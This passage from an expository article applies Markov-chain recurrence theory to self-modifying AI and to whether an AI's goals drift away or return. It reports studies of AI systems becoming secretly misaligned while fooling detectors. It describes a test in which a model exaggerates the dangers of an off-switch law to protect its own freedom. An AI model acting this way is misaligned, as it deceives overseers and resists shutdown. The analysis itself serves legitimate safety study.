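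Short runs are more informative about single rewrites, and Foster's criterion needs only data on single rewrites, but those data must include designs far from the original. Experimenters could start many short runs from heavily modified agents and check whether the next few rewrites tend to bring them back towards the original. The runs in these studies all start from the original agent, so they contain few observations of such a return. The experiments with recursive training come closest to what the theory needs, because experimenters know the sampling process and can calculate how strongly the real data pull the model back at every distance.

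### The alignment drift hypothesis

In 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examined the hypothesis that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for apparent alignment with fixed and unreliable tests. One argument for this is that alignment is a very specific state, so random changes should tend to lead out of it, and fixed tests can prevent this only for a limited time.

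Clymer and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in this argument. Developers correct misalignment they can see, so a system would have to become misaligned in a way that stays hidden, which is also a very specific state. The hypothesis therefore needs an asymmetry, such as many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned. They knew of no empirical test of this assumption.

#### The simulation of 10,000 agents

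To see how fast such a process might be, they simulated 10,000 agents that all started aligned. Each agent had its own random probability of becoming misaligned and its own chance of detection, and selection removed the agents that were caught. The share of aligned agents fell in proportion to the logarithm of the number of selection steps, so each tenfold increase in steps lowered it by about the same amount.

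The decline slows because the agents that change quickly disappear first. In the simulation, the expected time until a remaining agent became misaligned grew in proportion to the number of steps so far. The hazard after t steps is then about β/t for some constant β, like the hazard of 0.1/t in the earlier table, and without detection the aligned share falls roughly like

t^(−β).

For small β, this looks like a logarithmic decline at first.

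The constant β depends on how many agents start with a very low probability of change per step. Suppose the fraction of agents whose probability is below x is x^β. If β = 0.1, a quarter of the agents start below one in a million, and about 48% are still aligned after 1,000 steps. If β = 1, every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, as in the earlier case, and only about 0.1% of agents are still aligned after 1,000 steps.

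Clymer and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their simulation. When they started with fewer agents that rarely change, the expected time to misalignment still grew in proportion to the number of steps, but more slowly, and more misalignment went undetected before the process slowed down. They concluded that the process could be too slow to matter or very fast, depending on a distribution that nobody has measured for real systems.

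A second simulation, with only four parameters, represents training by gradual adjustment. Small random changes occasionally push the system towards misalignment, and a detector triggers corrections. Each correction makes the system more aligned, but also makes the detector slightly more likely to overstate alignment. Eventually the detector reports full alignment while actual alignment falls. Adding a penalty for distorting the detector stopped alignment from falling to zero. Such a penalty could exist in practice if the detector relies on parts of the model that are also needed for useful work.

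#### Tests on real language models

They also fine-tuned two language models and tested them on written scenarios that made the model choose between following the law and protecting itself. In one scenario, a policy team asks the model for arguments about a law requiring off-switches for AI, and the model can exaggerate the law's dangers to protect its own freedom. LLaMA-70B changed little. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which does not fit a steady decline in alignment, and the researchers could not explain why the two models differed. This pattern might indicate a tendency to return, but a single episode could also be chance.

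They found other evidence mixed as well. If the hypothesis is true, DeepSeek-R1-Zero should be especially likely to be misaligned, because the developers of this reasoning model did not train it to be harmless or honest. Yet its written reasoning appeared mostly benign. Most misalignment they had seen looked like imitation of characters from the training data or behaviour that training had rewarded, not goals that a model had arrived at by chance. They thought the hypothesis was probably false for the language-model agents of the time but might describe more powerful systems better.

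## Do infinite-time results apply to finite machines in a changing world?

The proofs about null recurrent and transient chains assume infinitely many designs, endless rewriting and a transition kernel that never changes. A real AI system has limited memory, makes a limited number of rewrites, and depends on hardware, data and people that keep changing. Each difference is a possible reason to doubt that the theory applies.

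### Finite memory

A computer with finite memory has finitely many designs. If each design can reach every other, they are all positive recurrent, so the system is certain to return to its original design, the average return time is finite, and the distinction between the three types seems pointless.

However, a finite average can be far too long to matter. Suppose the up-and-down walk has only 1,000 levels, from 0 to 999, and stays at 999 whenever it would otherwise go higher. The stationary probability still changes by a factor of p/q from each level to the next, so the mean return time to level 0 is

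1 + p/q + (p/q)² + ... + (p/q)⁹⁹⁹.

| p | Mean return time to level 0 | Approximate mixing time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | a few hundred thousand |
| 0.6 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷⁶ | 5,000 |

With p = 0.6, the walk still returns quickly in 80% of cases. In the other 20% it climbs to the top, and these cases account for almost all of the average return time. A computer making a billion rewrites per second since the beginning of the universe would have made about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. So for any period that matters, it is more accurate to say the walk has a 20% chance of leaving level 0 for good than to say it always returns.

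The *mixing time* in the table is the number of rewrites after which the probabilities of the levels are close to the stationary distribution, whatever the starting level. It can be much shorter than a return time. With p = 0.6, the walk climbs 0.2 levels per rewrite on average, so it is near the top after about 5,000 rewrites and then stays within a few levels of it. Such a system would grow without limit on an infinite machine, but on a finite one it settles near the memory limit. With p = 0.5, the share of time at level 0 after n rewrites at first falls like 1.6/√n, as in a null recurrent chain. It levels off at 0.1% after a few million rewrites.

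Until a system reaches its memory limit, the finite and infinite models give the same probabilities. Suppose a program starts at one gigabyte, has a terabyte available, and grows by at most one megabyte per rewrite. Reaching the limit would take at least 999,000 rewrites, or about 114 years at one rewrite per hour. The infinite model has no rule for what the system does once its memory is full. The system might, for example, delete old files to make room and lose part of its goal.

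#### Poincaré recurrence

In 1890, Henri Poincaré proved that an isolated mechanical system whose motion stays within a bounded region will return arbitrarily close to almost any state it starts from. Similarly, a deterministic program with finite memory must eventually repeat a state, and from then on it goes through the same cycle for ever. If no two states lead to the same next state, that cycle includes the program's first state. Otherwise, the program may start outside the cycle and never return to its first state.

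A 100-bit counter satisfies this condition and returns to its first state after 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. In a random chain with M equally common designs, the mean return time is M rewrites. By Harris's count, one terabyte allows about 10^(2.4 trillion) programs. At this scale the unit of time hardly matters, since measuring in years instead of nanoseconds lowers the exponent by only about 16.

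A large state space makes such long absences possible but does not guarantee them. A program that makes exact copies of itself returns to the same design at every step, however much memory it has.

### Language models as finite chains

The finite theory applies directly to one important kind of AI system. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) considers a language model with fixed weights that generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model can read at most the last K tokens, called its *context window*. It assigns a probability to each of the T tokens in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The state is the text in the window, so the chain has finitely many states.

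Windows that are not yet full are transient, because the text in them never gets shorter. The full windows form a single closed class, since every token always has a positive probability and any K tokens can therefore follow any others. The chain has exactly one stationary distribution, and it approaches this distribution from every prompt. After n tokens, the probability of each window differs from its limit by at most

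(1 − 2ε)ⁿᐟᴷ⁻¹,

with n/K rounded down. Here ε is the smallest probability with which one full window turns into another in K steps. Since K divides n in the exponent, this limit on the error falls more slowly for models with longer windows.

Zekri and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that writes only 0s and 1s and reads the last three digits, which gives 14 possible states. How quickly the chain reaches its stationary distribution depends strongly on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. It took about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and about 300 at a temperature of 1, but at 0.2 it had not reached the distribution after a million steps.

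For a full-sized model, the theorem gives no useful estimate of convergence time. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has roughly 10^9,628 possible full windows, and ε cannot be larger than one divided by that number, so the bound stays close to 1 for more than 10^9,600 tokens. Actual convergence may be much faster. If a model picked tokens at random, regardless of the text, no trace of the prompt would remain in its window after K tokens, but the bound would be just as weak.

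The result matters for a goal that exists only in the prompt. Such a goal drops out of the window after at most K further tokens unless the model restates it. If the model restates it in time with probability 99.9% each time, the goal lasts for about 1,000 restatements on average. A goal that comes from the weights does not face this risk because the weights stay fixed. The theorem assumes that the window is the system's only memory and that no token has probability zero. An agent that saves files has a much larger state. Some programs discard unlikely tokens, which may create several closed classes, and the prompt may then determine which one the text ends up in.

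### When the transition kernel changes

A chain's type is a property of one fixed kernel. If the kernel changes over time, the type of each kernel may not be enough to predict the chain's long-run behaviour.

For example, suppose two kernels A and B move the up-and-down walk upwards with these probabilities:

| | From an even level | From an odd level |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel A | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Kernel B | 0.1 | 0.8 |

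Otherwise the walk goes down, or stays put if it is at level 0. Each kernel is positive recurrent on its own, with a mean return time to level 0 of 3.4 rewrites for A and 2.7 for B. Under A, for instance, the walk readily goes up from an even level, but this takes it to an odd level, from which it usually comes back down.

Now suppose that the kernels alternate, starting with A at level 0. When the walk reaches level 1, B applies, and B moves it up from odd levels with probability 0.8. At level 2, A applies again. The kernel applied at each level is the one that tends to move the walk up, so the walk rises by 0.6 levels per rewrite on average. From level 1, it has a 75% chance of never returning to level 0. If it does return, it may stay at 0 for one rewrite and get out of step with the kernels. They then tend to move it down until another stay at 0 puts it back in step. Each time it reaches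 level 1 in step, it has another 75% chance of never returning to 0, so it eventually leaves for good with probability 1.

A developer who alternates between two tests could cause the same problem, even if each test alone would keep the system close to its original design. The remedy here is to include in the state which test comes next, which gives a single fixed kernel that is clearly transient. This works whenever the changes follow a fixed rule.

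#### Changes that respond to the system

*Random Walk in Changing Environment* (Amir, Benjamini and colleagues, 2015) studies random walks on networks with weighted links. At each step the walker picks a link with probability proportional to its weight, and the weights may change between steps. In the paper's example, Theseus wanders at random through an endless labyrinth whose rooms lie on a flat grid. He would be certain to find the exit if the labyrinth stayed fixed, but Daedalus keeps digging new passages between neighbouring rooms and can never close one.

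A random walk that would be recurrent in a fixed environment can become transient, with a positive probability of never returning to its starting point, if the environment changes in response to the walker's position. Amir and colleagues prove this with a walk on the grid in which every link starts with weight 1. Whenever the walker reaches a new place, the weight of the link to its right rises permanently to 2. The walk is transient even though each weight changes at most once and the walk would be recurrent if all weights were 1 or all were 2.

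Li and Park (2026), in *Recurrence and transience of random walks in monotonically changing environments*, proved a conjecture by Amir and colleagues about random walks on networks whose weights only rise, on a schedule that ignores the walker. If the weights approach those of a recurrent network, the walk visits every place infinitely often. If the network is transient at the start and the weights rise towards some limit, the walk stays transient, meaning it visits each place only finitely often.

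Lowering weights is more dangerous, even on a fixed schedule. Li and Park construct a walk on a line where the network is recurrent at every moment and in the limit, but the walker leaves for good with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The weights fall one after another from left to right. Where the weights have just fallen, the link behind the walker is weaker than the link ahead, so the walker tends to move outwards. In their opposite example, every network is transient, but the walker keeps returning because it meets temporary links back to the start before they disappear.

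The speed of change also matters. *Random walk in slowly changing environments* (2024) shows that if the weights stay within fixed bounds and change slowly enough, the walk has the same type as it would on the initial network.

New computer chips arrive largely independently of what an AI system does, but competitors, attackers and overseers react to it, as Daedalus reacts to Theseus. Retiring old tools and file formats weakens the links back to earlier designs. These theorems don't directly apply to AI systems because they require each link to have the same weight in both directions, and a rewrite may be easy to make but hard to undo.

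The theorems also guarantee only that return remains certain, not that it remains as frequent. The walk with p = 0.4 corresponds to weights of 1, 2/3, 4/9 and so on. If all the weights rise to 1, the walk becomes balanced. It still keeps returning to level 0, but the share of time it spends there tends to zero.

#### Conditions that survive change

Foster's criterion also applies when the kernel changes, provided that one score V, one set B and one amount γ satisfy its condition under every kernel the system may ever have. The average time to reach B from a design x is then at most V(x)/γ, because the proof uses the condition one rewrite at a time. In the example with kernels A and B, each kernel has such a score, but no single score works for both.

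In some cases, it is also enough for the pull to be reliable far from the original design. *Stability of adversarial Markov chains, with an application to adaptive MCMC algorithms* (2014) examines when a stable chain stays under control even though an adversary can choose its moves within a bounded region. Suppose a walk has p = 0.4, but an adversary chooses its moves on levels 0 to 10, still one level at a time. The adversary can keep sending the walk up to level 11, where the normal pull takes over. If the walk starts at level 11 or below, the probability that it is at level 21 or higher at any given time is at most (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%.

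Statisticians already use programs that change their own kernel. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) draws samples from a chosen distribution by running a chain whose stationary distribution is the chosen one. To get good samples sooner, adaptive versions adjust the kernel as they run. *Ergodicity of an Adaptive MCMC Sampler under a Probability Bound* (2026) proves that such a program converges to the chosen distribution under several conditions. The proof relies on the changes to the kernel becoming ever smaller as the program runs.

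Without such a condition, a shared stationary distribution is not enough. Suppose one kernel switches between goals A and B with probability 0.1 per rewrite, and another does so with probability 0.5. Under either kernel alone, the system pursues each goal half of the time. But if overseers apply the 0.1 kernel whenever the system has goal A and the 0.5 kernel whenever it has goal B, the system pursues A for 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%, of the time. Changes that respond to the system can therefore protect a goal as well as undermine it.

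### What counts as a return

Including the complete history in the state makes any process a Markov chain, but it also makes every state transient, because the history, like an archive that only grows, never returns to an earlier state. This holds both for a program that copies itself exactly forever and for one that changes beyond recognition. One might conclude that classifying states as transient or recurrent describes only our choice of state, not the system.

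Whether a system is recurrent depends on how its state is defined. If the state is the last K tokens, the language model of Zekri and colleagues is positive recurrent once its window is full. The same model is transient if the state is the whole text so far, as in Van Roy's description. Similarly, a program that copies itself forever is transient in Harris's tree, but would be an absorbing state if identical copies counted as one program.

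Two inferences between detailed and coarser descriptions are still valid. If the exact contents of a computer's memory recur infinitely often, so does the goal they contain. If a goal disappears for good, so does every design that has it. Neither inference works in reverse. Recurrence is therefore a stronger claim than transience about a detailed state, because the goal can recur even when that state does not.

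We can avoid the ambiguity in a claim about goals by specifying the set of designs to which the system returns. For example, whether a system will return to some design with its original goal does not depend on what else the state includes. Foster's argument can prove this return even if the set is infinite, because the average time to reach the set from state x is still at most V(x)/γ.

For example, suppose an agent keeps a log of all its rewrites, and each rewrite has at least a 1% chance of restoring its original code, whatever the log contains. Starting from any other code, the agent returns to the original after an average of at most 100 rewrites. Its complete state never recurs, because the log keeps growing. The 1% minimum has to hold for every complete state, because the code versions alone, like the goals, may not form a Markov chain.

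### Conclusions that do not require the full kernel

Nobody can write down the transition kernel of a real self-modifying system, and no algorithm could determine the type of every such system, even given its complete code. The conclusions one can still draw depend on how much one assumes.

Some conclusions depend only on which rewrites are possible, not on how likely each one is. Two earlier examples are that an irreversible rewrite makes a design transient, and that an irreducible chain on a finite machine loses and regains every goal infinitely often. Because these conclusions don't use probabilities, they can't be used to estimate how long a design will last or how long a lost goal will take to return.

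Hardware errors show that the mere possibility of losing a goal can matter little in practice. Any bit in a computer's memory may flip by accident, so any contents of the memory can in principle turn into any other, and no set of states that preserves a goal stored there is closed. At the rate of bit flips in the earlier storage calculation, the chance that 100 particular bits flip on the same day is about 10^−1,082. If losing the goal required all those flips in one day, the computer would wear out long before it happened.

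A bound that holds for every design gives much more useful conclusions. If every rewrite has at least a fixed minimum chance of restoring the original, then the average time until the original returns is limited, as in the example with the log. Similarly, a minimum hazard limits how long a goal lasts on average. Both conclusions require only a cautious estimate of one number, and they remain valid when the kernel changes, as long as the bound still holds.

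The bound on restoration has to cover designs that nobody has seen yet, so tests on existing designs support it only weakly. There would be better reason to trust it if a separate computer restored the original from read-only storage at random times and no design could interfere with that computer.

Other conclusions require precise probabilities. In the walk with 1,000 levels, the mean return time to level 0 is about 26 rewrites if p = 0.49 and about 6 × 10¹⁸ if p = 0.51. At one rewrite per second, an error of two percentage points at every level changes the mean return time from about 26 seconds to nearly 200 billion years. The time a system takes to leave a basin of corrigibility is similarly sensitive to small errors in the probabilities.

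### How far AI development runs without people

How much people contribute to each rewrite is one part of the kernel, and outsiders can partly observe it. Several companies published information about it in 2026. As long as people select, correct and reject changes, the kernel describes people and AI systems together.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components with humans still involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75% of the production code at Google DeepMind. The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

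AI can therefore write most of the code while people steer most of the changes. If the 12% of changes that people don't steer occurred independently, only about one in 600 series of three consecutive changes would involve no human steering. Longer unsteered series are probably more common in routine work, where unsteered changes are likely to cluster. But a new model depends on a great many changes, so hardly any new model could be produced without people.

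In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities. He used the term for AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug later systems. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that he also said AI agents already control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. He acknowledged that the laboratory was still far from having a system that develops its successors without human intervention.

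His remarks sound more optimistic than the October report, which found no significant acceleration. The two may be compatible, since AI can contribute a great deal to each model without making the whole process much faster. The situation may also have changed within a few weeks. Radar Digital notes that Google did not disclose how much of the recent improvement came from automated research. In both accounts, people are still part of the process, and Kavukcuoglu said that Google would keep it that way.

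OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides similar evidence. It reports that the company's systems can now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

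Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, one every 12 days. Even if each model counted as a full rewrite of the one before, 1,000 rewrites at this pace would take about 33 years. Theorems about endless series of rewrites are therefore a poor guide to the next few years of model releases, where the hazard at each rewrite matters more. The theorems are more relevant to agents that edit their own code, because these agents can make a hundred rewrites in a single experiment.

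A hazard measured while people are closely involved may not hold once they are less involved. Suppose a code change has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting a system's goal with human help and a one-in-10,000 chance without it. If people help with 88% of changes, the average hazard is about 1.3 in 100,000, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the changes made without them. If people stopped taking part altogether, the hazard would rise almost eightfold, even if the AI systems stayed the same. Companies are likely to withdraw people first where the systems have performed well in tests, so this change in the kernel would depend on the systems' own behaviour.
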